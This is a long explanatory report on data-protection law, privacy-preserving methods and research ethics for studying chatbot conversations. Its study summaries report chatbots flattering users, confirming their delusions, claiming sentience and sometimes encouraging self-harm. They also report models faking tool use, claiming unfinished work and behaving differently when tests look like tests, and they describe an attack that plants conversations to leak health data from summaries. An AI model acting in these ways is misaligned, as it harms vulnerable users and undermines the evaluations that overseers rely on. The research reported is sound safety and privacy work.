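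A researcher who gets chats from someone else has more exceptions. They don't have to contact each person if that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, for instance because the contact details are long out of date, but they should still publish a notice.

Researchers may also delay or withhold individual notices if notifying people would seriously impair the research. The EDPB calls this covert research and accepts it only where strictly necessary, with safeguards such as ethical review. The GDPR itself has no such exception for organisations that reuse data they collected directly from people. It would also be hard to argue that a notice would change users' behaviour when researchers are studying chats those users have already written.

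A label that a program adds to a chat, such as "likely to be depressed", can be new personal data. The EDPB treats such a label like data from another source, so the wider exceptions can apply to it. But those exceptions don't remove a company's duty to tell users that it is reusing their chats.

### Sensitive data and the required safeguards

Because special category data need an exception as well as a legal basis, legitimate interest alone is never enough. The EDPB discusses three routes for research:

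- **Explicit consent**, which can be broad or dynamic.
- **Data that people have clearly made public themselves.** They must have deliberately chosen to make the information available to everyone. A post by a friend doesn't count, and a private chat with a company's model doesn't either.
- **An EU or national law that permits the research.** The EDPB lists Danish, Finnish, French, German, Icelandic, Italian and Swedish provisions, among others, but has not reviewed them.

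The last route matters most for large collections of chats, because researchers can't get explicit consent from everyone mentioned in them. Under this route, the same study could be lawful in one country and unlawful in another.

All researchers who use the research provisions must protect the people in the data. They should use anonymised data if it can answer the research question, pseudonymised data if not, and directly identifiable data only when strictly necessary. If they use large amounts of sensitive data, they must also formally assess the risks to people. Depending on the study, they may need review by an ethics committee, a secure system that lets researchers analyse chats without downloading them, or penalties for trying to identify people in the data.

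### Looking for self-harm in a million chats

Suppose a company in the EU wants to know how often people talk to its chatbot about harming themselves, and whether the model responds well. It plans to run a detector over a million conversations and have researchers read some of the flagged ones. Conversations about self-harm reveal information about health, and the detector has to process every conversation to find them, so the company needs an exception to the GDPR's ban on processing sensitive data before it can start.

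**If the company works alone** and keeps the results private, it may not be able to use the research provisions. It would then have to show that the study is compatible with its original reasons for collecting the chats, unless those reasons already included safety checks. Legitimate interest is a plausible legal basis, because preventing self-harm is a serious aim. But the company would still have to explain why it needs a million chats rather than, say, 50,000.

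An exception for the health data is harder to find. A national research law may not cover unpublished internal work, so the company would probably have to rely on explicit consent. Users who agree may differ from those who refuse, which could make self-harm look more or less common than it is. The EDPB also says that researchers shouldn't rely on consent from people whose condition severely affects their ability to give it, and these may include some of the users the company most wants to learn about. A user who writes that their sister cuts herself also can't consent for her.

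If the company and a university write a research plan together, have an ethics committee review it, and agree to publish the results, the project looks much like the EDPB's start-up example. The study would probably count as scientific research and benefit from the presumption of compatibility. If both help decide the study's purpose and what data it needs, they are joint controllers and share responsibility, even if only the company handles the chats. They may use different legal bases, such as the public interest for the university and legitimate interest for the company.

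They still need an exception for the health data, but they are more likely to find a national research law that fits. Such a law could also cover information about the sister, whom nobody can ask for consent. The company would have to tell its users about the study in advance, and it can't plausibly claim that this would take too much effort if it has their email addresses. To reduce the risk, the company could run the detector on its own servers and give the university only counts and a small sample of chats with identifying details removed.

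**An independent researcher** might instead download a collection of chats that someone else has published. The researcher is the controller for the study. They can qualify as a scientist through proven experience rather than a doctorate, and publishing the work will help, but they may not have access to an ethics committee.

The researcher would take a risk by arguing under *EDPS v SRB* that a collection without names is anonymous for them. Anyone can download a public collection, including people who know the users and recognise their stories.

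If the chats are personal data, the researcher will probably rely on legitimate interest. Without contact details, they may not have to notify users individually, but they should publish a notice. The health data are again the main problem. Users who knowingly chose to publish their conversations may have made their own information public, but that choice would not cover the sister's. Users who only accepted long terms of service, or shared a link with a friend, probably have not made their information public. No authority appears to have decided how this applies to published collections of chats.

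The researcher might also want to use a commercial model as the detector. That means sending a million conversations to another company, so the researcher would need either a contract that limits the company to following their instructions or a separate justification for sharing the data.

All three should decide beforehand what to do if they find someone who seems to be in danger. One possible safeguard the EDPB lists is a promise not to use results to affect participants. This protects users from a researcher who might report them to an employer or insurer. But the EDPB also asks researchers whose work could affect someone's healthcare to consider how to inform that person. A company can contact a user or show them a helpline number, but the independent researcher usually can't, and the chat may be years old.

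### When a trained model counts as personal data

If the company trains its detector on these chats, the detector may contain personal data. In its 2024 opinion, the EDPB said that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data about the people it was trained on, or get such data by querying it, whether deliberately or by accident. The assessment must consider all the means that the controller or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. National authorities decide case by case, partly from the developer's documentation of how it limited personal data in training and tested the model against attacks.

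A model trained on conversations is not automatically anonymous or automatically personal data. A small detector that only outputs "self-harm" or "no self-harm" would probably be easier to defend as anonymous than a chatbot trained on the same conversations, because the chatbot might repeat a passage from one of them.

The EDPB's draft on anonymisation offers a way to tell whether a conclusion about someone comes from their own data. Suppose researchers train one detector on a set of conversations, and a second on the same set with everything about one user, Anna, removed. If both detectors are equally good at telling from a new message that Anna is at risk, they are using general patterns in how people write. The conclusion about Anna is still personal data, but it doesn't show that the detector contains her data. If only the first detector can reach that conclusion, it contains information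 about her.

Retraining a small detector to check this takes little compute, but retraining a large language model to check it for each user would be impractical. The draft also allows a developer to show that the conclusion could have come from general knowledge or from data about the wider population.

Whether the model is anonymous matters most if the company used the chats unlawfully. If the model is anonymous, the EDPB says that the GDPR doesn't apply to running it and that the breach should not make its later use unlawful. Authorities can still punish the company for the breach, and the GDPR applies to any new conversations the company feeds into the model. If the model does contain personal data, authorities have to judge how far the breach affects its later use. Another company that adopts the model should check whether the developer trained it lawfully.

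The EDPB's opinion leaves important gaps for chat research. It does not cover special category data or the compatibility of purposes, as the law firm A&O Shearman notes in *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development*. The opinion also predates *EDPS v SRB*, so it is not fully clear when a model can be anonymous for one organisation and personal data for another.

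### When stored activations count as personal data

Activations are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. Interpretability researchers often save them to study how the model represents something, such as a user's distress. No European authority appears to have decided when activations from a person's chat are personal data, so researchers have to apply the GDPR's general definition.

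Activations stored with a user number are almost certainly personal data for anyone who can connect that number to a user. Removing the number may not change this for a company that still has the chats, because the company could run them through the same model again and see which activations match. Under the EDPB's draft, information can relate to a person even if someone has to process it to find the connection.

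The answer is less certain for an outside researcher who receives only the activations. It depends on whether the researcher could realistically recover the text, or enough facts to single someone out, and on what other data they can get. If they can link the activations to a person and detect signs of self-harm in the activations, they have health data. Activations averaged over a million chats are much more likely to be anonymous, because they reveal little about any one user.

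This uncertainty matters when a user asks the company to delete a chat. If the chat's activations are personal data, the company will normally have to delete them too. That is easiest if it has recorded which chat they came from, but the record also makes it easier to trace the activations back to the user. The GDPR doesn't require anyone to keep identifiers just to answer such requests, so a team that no longer needs the record can delete it, along with the original chats. If a user later asks the team to delete their activations, it may be unable to find them.

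## How do researchers study real conversations and model internals?

Researchers who may lawfully use people's conversations can't always read them. Companies often restrict which staff can see users' chats, so their researchers work from counts and summaries produced by a model that reads the text. Outside researchers mostly depend on conversations that people have agreed to share. Both groups can learn a lot about ordinary use this way, but much less about harms that are rare or build up over months.

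### How Clio summarises conversations

Anthropic built a system called Clio to study how people use its Claude models without having staff read their chats. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

1. A model reads each conversation and notes a few facts about it, such as the language and what the user asked for. Its instructions tell it to leave out private details.
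2. Another model converts each description into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for similar descriptions. A standard algorithm uses them to group the conversations into clusters.
3. Clio discards any cluster that comes from too few accounts or conversations.
4. A model writes a title and summary for each remaining cluster, again without private details.
5. A model checks the summaries and removes any cluster that still contains private information.
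6. Clio sorts the clusters into a hierarchy, so an analyst can go from "writing assistance" down to help with a dark comedy.

Clio might put a job applicant's conversation in a cluster about cover letters even if the applicant mentions their chemotherapy. That protects the user, but a researcher who wants to know how often people confide an illness to a chatbot would have to run Clio with that specific question.

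Clio is fairly accurate on broad topics. It put 94% of about 19,500 synthetic conversations into the right category, and 84% of a similar set about harmful subjects. Reviewers compared 200 real conversations with their summaries and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. The main problem was that summaries of long conversations on several topics sometimes left out some of the user's requests. In a test on 5,000 conversations, no private information reached the final clusters.

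Someone had to read those 200 conversations, and Anthropic lets a small number of employees read chats for limited purposes, such as enforcing its rules or auditing its safety systems. In ordinary research with Clio, employees cannot see the raw text, according to Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data*.

Anthropic relaxes these protections when it uses Clio to enforce its rules. It drops the minimum cluster size and the final privacy check, and authorised staff can trace results back to accounts. In one case, Clio found many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic, which exposed a network of automated accounts producing spam. No single conversation broke the rules, so a person reading them one at a time would probably have missed the network.

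### Measuring harm in a million conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used Clio's approach to study how often Claude might harm users by distorting their beliefs, making moral judgements for them or taking over their personal decisions. They analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025. A small model filtered out irrelevant chats, such as routine technical work, and a stronger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe". The researchers then clustered descriptions of what had happened.

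About 1 in 1,300 conversations had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs. About 1 in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for example in an acute crisis. According to the descriptions of some clusters, Claude told users that a conspiracy against them, or their identity as a prophet, was "CONFIRMED".

Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm because they could rarely see what users did after a conversation. They say privacy restrictions limited them to single transcripts. If someone sends a break-up message that Claude wrote, regrets it a week later and says so in a new chat, the researchers can't connect the two chats. In 0.048% of conversations, they found signs that a user had actually adopted a distorted belief, and they think the true figure is probably higher.

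Sharma and colleagues also wanted to know whether these conversations had become more common over a year, but Anthropic keeps ordinary chats for only a limited time. So they used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down, which Anthropic keeps for longer. The share with moderate or severe potential for harm rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers couldn't tell whether Claude had changed, users had become more open about their problems, or different people had started leaving ratings. Ordinary chats would have ruled out the last explanation, but using them would have required Anthropic to keep millions of people's conversations for a year.

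Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm, which would be hard to learn without the ratings. This is a problem for methods that look for unhappy users. OpenAI, for example, has models search past ChatGPT conversations for signs that the user's mood got worse, then work out whether ChatGPT did something wrong. Those conversations are about twice as likely as others to contain violations of OpenAI's rules for its models. The method can find faults that nobody thought to look for, but it would probably miss harmful conversations that please the user, such as one in which ChatGPT tells him he is a prophet.

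### Testing a new model on old conversations

Companies can also use past conversations to test a model before releasing it. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues did this with about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Software first removed names and other identifying information. The researchers then cut off each conversation after one of the user's messages and had the new model write the next reply. Another model checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing sexual content or lying about which tools it had used.

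A model may behave better when a conversation looks like a test, and tests built from real conversations are harder to recognise. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether conversations were tests, it labelled 5.1% of the replayed conversations and 5.4% of those from actual use as tests. It labelled at least 98.9% of conventional tests as tests.

When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half, the method correctly predicted the direction in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for a set of deliberately difficult prompts. But its forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better overall than assuming nothing would change. One fault, in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something, was 21 times more common than predicted. Williams and colleagues mainly blame differences between their test software and the real product, which more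 user data wouldn't have fixed.

The conversations came only from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers left out temporary chats and any conversations from business customers, software built on OpenAI's models, or its coding agent Codex. They also left out chats with attached files, for technical reasons. People may well use temporary chats to discuss the subjects they least want on record, so the sample could miss some of the most sensitive conversations.

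The method also stops after one new reply, so it can show that a model would encourage a user's delusion but not whether the user would believe the reply.

### Public collections of chats

Outside researchers can use public collections instead. The best known is WildChat, whose creators gave people free access to ChatGPT models in 2023 and 2024 if they agreed to the publication of their conversations without names. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested how well WildChat can replace private data in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* They had five OpenAI models write new replies to about 100,000 WildChat conversations, then compared the rates of misbehaviour with those in OpenAI's own traffic.

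WildChat, which anyone can download, generally showed which faults were common and which were rare. Its estimates were rough, with 95% within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. In a similar comparison by Williams and colleagues, the average estimate was off by a factor of 2.4 using WildChat and 1.8 using recent private conversations, so using the public data lost fairly little accuracy.

It did much worse on faults connected with AI agents, such as a model claiming to have finished work it hadn't done. Its errors on those faults were about 37 times larger than on others. About two-thirds of the WildChat sample had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting, so it has little in common with a long task in which a model uses tools. Outsiders also can't easily tell how far to trust WildChat for other companies' models. Sheahan and Carroll could check its estimates only because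 they work at OpenAI and also had the private data.

### Conversations that users donate

Researchers who want longer histories can ask users to donate them. For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), 300 people used their GDPR right to a copy of their data and passed their ChatGPT histories to the researchers. Those histories covered longer periods and had more exchanges per conversation than those of 300 heavy WildChat users. The team promised not to share the donated histories and to delete them within three years of finishing the project. This limits the risk to donors, but once the histories are deleted, nobody will be able to check the analysis against the original chats.

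*From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) describes a different arrangement, in which the researchers kept no link between donors and their histories. The consent form warned that the researchers couldn't delete a history later because they wouldn't know whose it was, but it allowed them to use the data in future research. They also edited the prompts they quoted, for example to remove places that might show where someone lived.

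In February 2026, researchers collected 202,590 ChatGPT conversations donated by 1,252 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, and software immediately replaced names and places with general labels. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) used this collection to study the remaining risks to health privacy, and *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) used it to study what the text could still reveal. Donors had also given their age, gender and country in a survey, so researchers could check any guesses about these details against the survey answers.

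People who donate their chats can also differ from those who don't. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) studied users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, and compared 237 participants who donated with others who didn't. Donors were more likely to be single, had used chatbots for longer, and had told the chatbots more about themselves. People with higher well-being were less likely to donate, and so were those who used the service most intensely. The researchers corrected for these differences statistically, but this can't account for differences they didn't measure.

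### Nineteen people with delusions

Donated chats have given researchers their closest look so far at conversations that harmed users. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied 19 people whose chatbot use had harmed them psychologically. Some answered an online survey, and others came through a support group, which removed identifying details before sharing their chats. Relatives provided some of the histories, and one participant had died by suicide while messaging a chatbot. An IRB approved the study.

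The histories contained 391,562 messages. The team read samples, listed 28 things to look for, and had a Gemini model label every message. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages, and the chatbots presented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of theirs. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of cases, and encouraged or helped with self-harm in 9.9%.

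These figures describe 19 people who came forward because something had gone wrong, so they don't show how common such conversations are. The study also had no comparison group. Conversations tended to continue much longer after the user or chatbot expressed romantic interest, but the study can't show whether the romance kept people talking or long conversations led to romance.

The study does show how the problem developed in individual cases, which Clio's summaries can't. One person started out using a chatbot to write fiction and came to believe it was a sentient version of one of the characters. Someone had to follow that person through successive conversations to find this out.

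### What interpretability needs from users

Interpretability researchers study a model's internals by running text through it and recording its activations. To learn how it represents a user's distress, for example, they need messages from distressed people and similar messages from people who aren't distressed. They can break the activations down into features, which are patterns that each tend to respond to one idea. To name a feature, they read the passages that trigger it most strongly.

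Public text is often good enough for studying model internals. The website Neuronpedia publishes features from various models, including GPT-2, an old OpenAI model. A language model labelled one GPT-2 feature "references to privacy issues and concerns". The examples for this feature come from 24,576 short passages of public web text, so anyone can check the label against them.

If the strongest examples were private chats, the site couldn't publish them, and the company's own researchers might not be allowed to read them. A model could still suggest a label, but nobody could check whether the label "distress" matched actual distress or just messages with many exclamation marks.

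Web pages are a poor substitute for some real chatbot conversations. They contain plenty of sad writing, but very little that resembles what someone writes after thousands of messages to a chatbot they believe is their girlfriend. Researchers can have a model generate such messages, but they are then studying how that model imitates people rather than how people behave.

### Training on synthetic text

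The clearest documented case of privacy limiting interpretability work comes from Rakuten, a Japanese internet company that wanted to filter names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses out of messages to its AI agents. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes how the two companies did this with probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations. Because real personal information is so sensitive, they trained the probes entirely on synthetic messages, then tested them on real ones.

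The real messages varied more in length and format than the synthetic ones, and contained a different mix of personal information. Goodfire tried probes that read the activations directly and others that read features extracted by a sparse autoencoder, a tool for splitting activations into separate ideas. The feature-based probes generalized considerably better to real messages. A small language model that the researchers had trained for the same task, also on synthetic text, was equally good at finding the exact boundaries of each piece of personal information and better at finding at least half of each piece.

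Rakuten deployed the feature-based probes, so training on synthetic text still produced a workable result. But the companies had to test on real messages to learn which method worked. Synthetic messages alone would have given them much less reason to avoid the probes that read activations directly.

Few papers give privacy as their reason for training probes on synthetic text. Researchers also use synthetic text because it is cheap, comes with labels, and can include situations that rarely occur in practice. Training on real data wouldn't remove every problem. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), which describes probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks, found that both probes and language-model classifiers still struggle when the text they classify changes.

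*Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026) argues that the range of examples matters more than how hard the task is. If so, someone who has never seen the real conversations is at a disadvantage, because they don't know which situations to include. Summaries of the conversations can help. The programmer Simon Willison quotes an Anthropic employee on how the company made Claude less likely to refuse harmless requests. Staff looked at the topics Clio had found, then had people and models write new examples on those topics without using the conversations themselves.

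### Are summaries enough?

Researchers can answer many questions without reading individual chats, such as what people use Claude for or which harmless requests its safety filters wrongly block. Clio showed, for example, that Anthropic's filters were flagging the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters. Rare harms and long histories are harder to study this way, and outsiders have a harder time running checks.

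A harm that occurs once in a million conversations would turn up only once or twice in Sharma and colleagues' sample, and Clio discards clusters that small. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio isn't useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse. OpenAI's method of replaying conversations has the same weakness, since a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations probably won't appear in a sample of one million.

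A model can still count rare cases without clustering them, but even a small error rate then matters a lot. If a classifier wrongly flagged one in every thousand harmless conversations, it would raise about 1,000 false alarms in a million conversations. If the true rate of severe cases were 0.076%, those million conversations would contain only 760 severe cases.

Sharma and colleagues report that over 95% of their model's ratings were within one level of a human's. This measure is lenient, since it counts a "moderate" case rated "severe" as agreement. The researchers warn readers not to treat their rates as precise.

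Moore and colleagues could check their rarest labels by reading the messages. Their model flagged 81 messages as expressing suicidal thoughts, and two researchers agreed with 69 of them. They agreed with only 82 of the 133 flagged for violent thoughts. If no one had read the messages, the study would have overstated the number expressing violent thoughts by more than half. A company can do the same check by letting a few authorised people read only the flagged chats, rather than opening every chat to its researchers.

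The typical conversation in Moore and colleagues' data had 14 messages, but some users exchanged tens of thousands of messages across hundreds of conversations. A method that analyses one conversation at a time would capture very little of such a history. Linking a user's conversations is technically possible, since Anthropic can already trace Clio's results to accounts when it enforces its rules. A company could have a model summarise each user's whole history and then combine the summaries, but this would involve building a detailed profile of every user.

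Researchers who use summaries also need some information about what happened outside the chat. Anthropic tells participants in its research interviews that it may combine their answers with aggregated summaries of how they use Claude. That could connect what people say about their lives with what they do on the service, but only for those willing to be interviewed.

In spring 2026, Anthropic let three outside institutions design and run their own studies with Clio, which it now calls Anthropic Insights. It believes these were the first public, independent studies by outsiders of an AI company's usage data. Stanford and Oxford each got results from about 250,000 ordinary Claude conversations, and METR, a group that evaluates AI models, got results from about 250,000 sessions with Anthropic's coding agent.

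The outside researchers could choose their own questions, which is an improvement on reading the company's reports. But Anthropic paid for the runs and reviewed every cluster by hand before sharing it. It also excluded business customers and companies that build their own software on Claude. OpenAI's study made similar exclusions, so these studies can show little about how AI agents behave inside other companies. Some of these customers have agreements that Anthropic won't keep their data, and it excludes them even when it uses Clio to look for abuse.

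Outsiders who receive only clusters can't check whether the clusters describe the conversations correctly. Sharma and colleagues noticed during development that some summaries didn't quite match the transcripts. They published the instructions they gave the models, so another team can repeat the method on WildChat or on donated chats, but not on the same conversations. Companies hesitate to release usage data partly to protect privacy and partly, Tamkin and colleagues say, because competitors could learn from it.

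Even summaries can reveal private information. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) built a local copy of Clio and filled it with synthetic medical chats and real ones from WildChat. In their tests, an outsider who knew a few facts about someone and could add conversations to the data could sometimes make the summaries reveal that person's illness. The attack worked on at most 65% of the targeted chats, and the automatic privacy check failed to catch major leaks.

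Anthropic commissioned a privacy audit for the pilot, and the auditors couldn't identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit didn't consider whether a researcher, or someone a researcher knows, could plant conversations. They didn't attack the live system, where an attacker might need to plant a very large number of conversations.

*Urania* (2025) offers stronger protection through differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that limits how much any one person's data can change the published result. This would make it safer to share summaries widely. But differential privacy also hides whatever depends on a single person, so a researcher couldn't use those summaries to find the one user whom a chatbot had talked into suicide.

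## Why can a company run studies that a university cannot?

A company that runs a chatbot can study its users' old conversations. It can also give some users a different version and measure how they respond, usually without seeking their consent or a review board's approval. Academics who wanted to experiment on the same users would normally need both, unless the board agreed to waive consent.

### Product tests and research

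Companies call this kind of comparison an A/B test. They randomly show some users version A of a product and others version B, then look at what each group does. Google, Microsoft and other large technology companies reportedly each run more than 10,000 of these tests a year, according to Stanford's Graduate School of Business. Many concern small details, such as the subject line of an email.

The Common Rule generally doesn't cover companies' A/B tests because no federal agency funds them. Companies tend to describe these tests as product improvement, but a privately funded company would usually be outside the rule even if it called them science. The main exceptions are companies that make drugs, biological products and medical devices, which have their own federal rules.

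*The Facebook study and the Common Rule* (2014) lists President Clinton and the committee that investigated the government's radiation experiments among those who wanted to extend the Common Rule to all research on people. The prevailing view was that this would be cumbersome and impractical to enforce. That objection is hard to dispute for tests of email subject lines, but much easier to dispute for a test of whether a chatbot makes people lonely.

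Studies with a university partner usually get reviewed, because university policies often cover research regardless of who pays for it. In 2010, for example, the political scientist James Fowler got approval from his review board at the University of California, San Diego, for an experiment with voting messages on Facebook that reached about 60 million people. He asked the board to waive consent because the risk was minimal. But when academics helped Facebook with another large experiment two years later, no university board reviewed it.

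### The Facebook experiment

For one week in January 2012, Facebook changed the selection of friends' posts that 689,003 users saw in their News Feeds. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) described the experiment in the journal PNAS. They wanted to know whether emotions spread between people who only read each other's posts.

Software classed a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one positive or negative word. It then hid some positive posts from one group of users and some negative posts from another. Each of these posts had a 10% to 90% chance, depending on the user, of being left out of the feed on a given viewing, but people could still find it on the page of the friend who posted it. Each group had its own control group, whose feeds lost a similar share of posts at random.

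People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand words they wrote, and about four more negative words per 10,000. The group that saw fewer negative posts changed in the opposite direction by similarly small amounts. The largest of these effects was only 2% of a standard deviation, and the researchers could detect it because each group had about 155,000 people who posted during the week. Word counts are also a crude measure of mood, because someone whose friends seem less cheerful may write less cheerfully without feeling any worse.

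The paper said that users had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's Data Use Policy when they opened their accounts. This claim was weak because the policy in force that January didn't mention research, and nobody could refuse the experiment or leave it. Some of the users may have been teenagers, since the only selection condition stated in the paper is that people viewed Facebook in English.

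Hancock was a professor at Cornell University, and Guillory was a doctoral student there at the time. The Laboratorium's *Parsing The Facebook Study's Authorship and Review* (2014), a post on the law professor James Grimmelmann's blog, sets out what each side said about the review. Cornell said its IRB had decided that Hancock was not directly engaged in research on people, because Facebook had run the experiment independently and given him only the results. But the PNAS paper credits all three authors with designing the research. Susan Fiske, who edited it, said the authors had told her that Cornell's board had approved the study as work on an existing dataset, but deciding that a study needs no review is different from approving it. Fiske thought Facebook had reviewed the experiment "in some unspecified way".

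Under Cornell's reasoning, a professor can help plan an experiment, let the company run it, and analyse the results without the university's board considering the participants. This is similar to the two-study loophole for crowdworkers.

After a public outcry, the journal's editor-in-chief, Verma, published an *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*. Verma wrote that Facebook had no duty to follow the Common Rule, although the journal's policy is to follow it, and that the editors had considered the paper fit to publish. But Verma added that the data collection "may have involved practices that were not fully consistent" with obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out.

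### Is it worse to test a change than to make it?

Meyer (2015) argues in *Two Cheers for Corporate Experimentation* that much of the criticism of company experiments rests on a mistake she calls the "A/B illusion". Companies constantly change their products without good evidence about the effects, and people mostly accept this. If a company may give everyone an untested version, Meyer sees no reason to be more suspicious when it gives that version to half its users and measures the effects. She thinks companies should test continually and are sometimes morally obliged to.

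There is some evidence that people think this way. *Are randomised controlled trials ethical?* quotes a 2019 paper by Meyer and colleagues covering 16 studies with 5,873 participants. Participants often approved of introducing either of two policies for everyone but disapproved of a randomised experiment to find out which was better.

Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, reply that this pattern can arise even if nobody dislikes experiments. Suppose 30% of people can't eat dairy and another 30% can't eat peanuts. A dairy dessert and a peanut dessert are each unacceptable to 30%, but an experiment that randomly serves one or the other is unacceptable to 60%. When Dietvorst and colleagues reanalysed seven of the nine scenarios by comparing the experiment with whichever policy a person liked less, the average ratings were almost the same, at 3.48 for the experiment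 and 3.44 for the worse policy. Each person in the original studies had rated only one policy, so the reanalysis depends on an estimate of how people would have rated both.

Another team found experiment aversion when it repeated an original study exactly, but concluded from six modified versions that the effect was not robust. In *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023) question whether the modified versions justify that conclusion.

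Meyer's argument depends on both versions being acceptable for everyone, not on how common the attitude is. It works less well for Facebook, which had no obvious reason to hide cheerful posts from all its users. Grimmelmann points out on his blog, The Laboratorium (2015), that the paper read like pure research, which made it hard to believe that Facebook was simply trying to improve the News Feed. Dietvorst and colleagues give the example of the dating site OkCupid, which lied to customers about how well they matched a potential date. Someone can object to that lie, whether the site tells it to everyone or to a test group, and still accept ordinary A/B tests.

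*The Law and Ethics of Experiments on Social Media Users* (Grimmelmann, 2015) objects to these experiments mainly because they lack consent and institutional oversight. Critics can also point to their scale, their secrecy and the vulnerability of some users. Scale is the weakest of these objections, because a change for everyone affects more people than a test does. Secrecy is a better reason to treat tests differently from ordinary product changes. When a company changes a product for everyone, users can discuss the change and complain, but someone in a test group may never learn that other people have a different version.

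An A/B test includes whoever is using the product, including vulnerable people. A trial with consent can exclude people in a crisis or give them a helpline number. Releasing an untested change to everyone also reaches vulnerable people, but when the possible harm is serious, that supports testing on volunteers first rather than on users who don't know they are being studied.

### The flattering version of ChatGPT

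OpenAI's experience in spring 2025 supports both sides of this argument. The company was A/B testing possible updates to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that users preferred a version known internally as HH and were more likely to return to it daily. But the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought that HH "felt off" because it too readily prolonged conversations and told users they were right. According to The Decoder, management released it in late April anyway, then withdrew it soon after, when people complained about the flattery.

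The release to everyone was a bigger problem than the test, as Meyer's argument would predict. The test was flawed because it measured how often people returned to the chatbot. People may well return more often to one that flatters them, so flattery would have improved the result. OpenAI has explained that the safety evaluations that could block a release focused mostly on direct harms by malicious users. A chatbot that was too agreeable to ordinary users could easily pass them.

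An independent review board would have had reason to ask whether HH could harm the people in the test, and perhaps to require OpenAI to measure their well-being. It would not have decided whether OpenAI could release the model. Review might therefore have produced better evidence, but the company could still have ignored it, as it ignored its own staff's warning.

### Who reviews studies at AI companies

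AI companies do submit some studies to ethics review, particularly when they recruit volunteers and plan to publish. In 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab analyzed ordinary users and ran a trial with volunteers to study how ChatGPT affects people's emotions. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe et al., 2025) reports both, and *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) describes the trial in more detail.

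To study ordinary users, OpenAI ran automated classifiers on more than 3 million conversations, without anyone reading them, to look for signs such as loneliness or affection towards the chatbot. The researchers also followed about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode and received 4,076 answers to a short survey. Most of the heavy users rarely showed these signs, but a few did so in more than half of their conversations. An average across all users, like the one in the Facebook experiment, could easily hide an effect on such a small group.

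The trial enrolled 2,539 American adults, of whom 981 finished. They used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, on special accounts that OpenAI set up. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to different kinds of conversation. Participants gave explicit consent and received details of mental health support, and those who finished got $100. OpenAI removed personal details from the conversations before passing them to MIT.

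People who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended up lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. The researchers didn't assign how long people used it, so this may partly be because lonely people chose to use it more. The study also had no group without a chatbot. Still, MIT could not have given people these versions of ChatGPT without OpenAI's help.

The table shows who reviewed these studies and three others. In the last one, *Behavioral nudges in social media ads show limited ability*, academics used Meta's A/B testing tool to compare vaccination advertisements in six countries. They didn't ask people for consent, and their review board accepted this because Meta gave the academics only aggregate results.

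| Study | Who reviewed it |
|---|---|
| Facebook's News Feed experiment | Facebook, in an unspecified way; Cornell's IRB decided no review was required |
| Google DeepMind's harmful manipulation study | An in-house committee chaired by independent academics |
| OpenAI and MIT's trial | WCG, a commercial IRB |
| OpenAI's analysis of ordinary users | The main text names no ethics reviewer |
| Vaccination advertisements on Meta | The University of Texas at Austin's IRB, which found the study exempt |

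Each kind of review can have conflicts of interest. A company chooses the members of an in-house committee and pays a commercial IRB. A university's board belongs to an institution that wants its researchers to succeed. The more important difference is that a company outside the Common Rule can decide which of its studies a board reviews.

Phang and colleagues write that platform users should know about any experiment on their emotional well-being and opt in to it. OpenAI and MIT followed this principle in the trial, where one group talked to a more emotionally engaging voice. But companies ordinarily don't ask users to opt in to A/B tests, and HH was also unusually warm towards users. The principle does little to protect users if a company can call a change in its chatbot's personality a product test.

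### Research with teenagers

The difference between research and product launches is especially large for teenagers. The US health department has extra rules for research with children, and many universities also apply them to studies the department doesn't fund. Researchers normally need permission from at least one parent, and the child's own agreement (assent) if the child is old enough to give it. Some riskier studies require permission from both parents. A review board can waive parental permission where it wouldn't reasonably protect the child, as in research on neglected or abused children, but the researchers must then provide another safeguard.

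These rules protect teenagers who may not recognise a risk or may feel unable to refuse an adult. They also affect who takes part, because a 15-year-old who confides in a chatbot out of fear of their parents is unlikely to ask those parents to sign a permission form.

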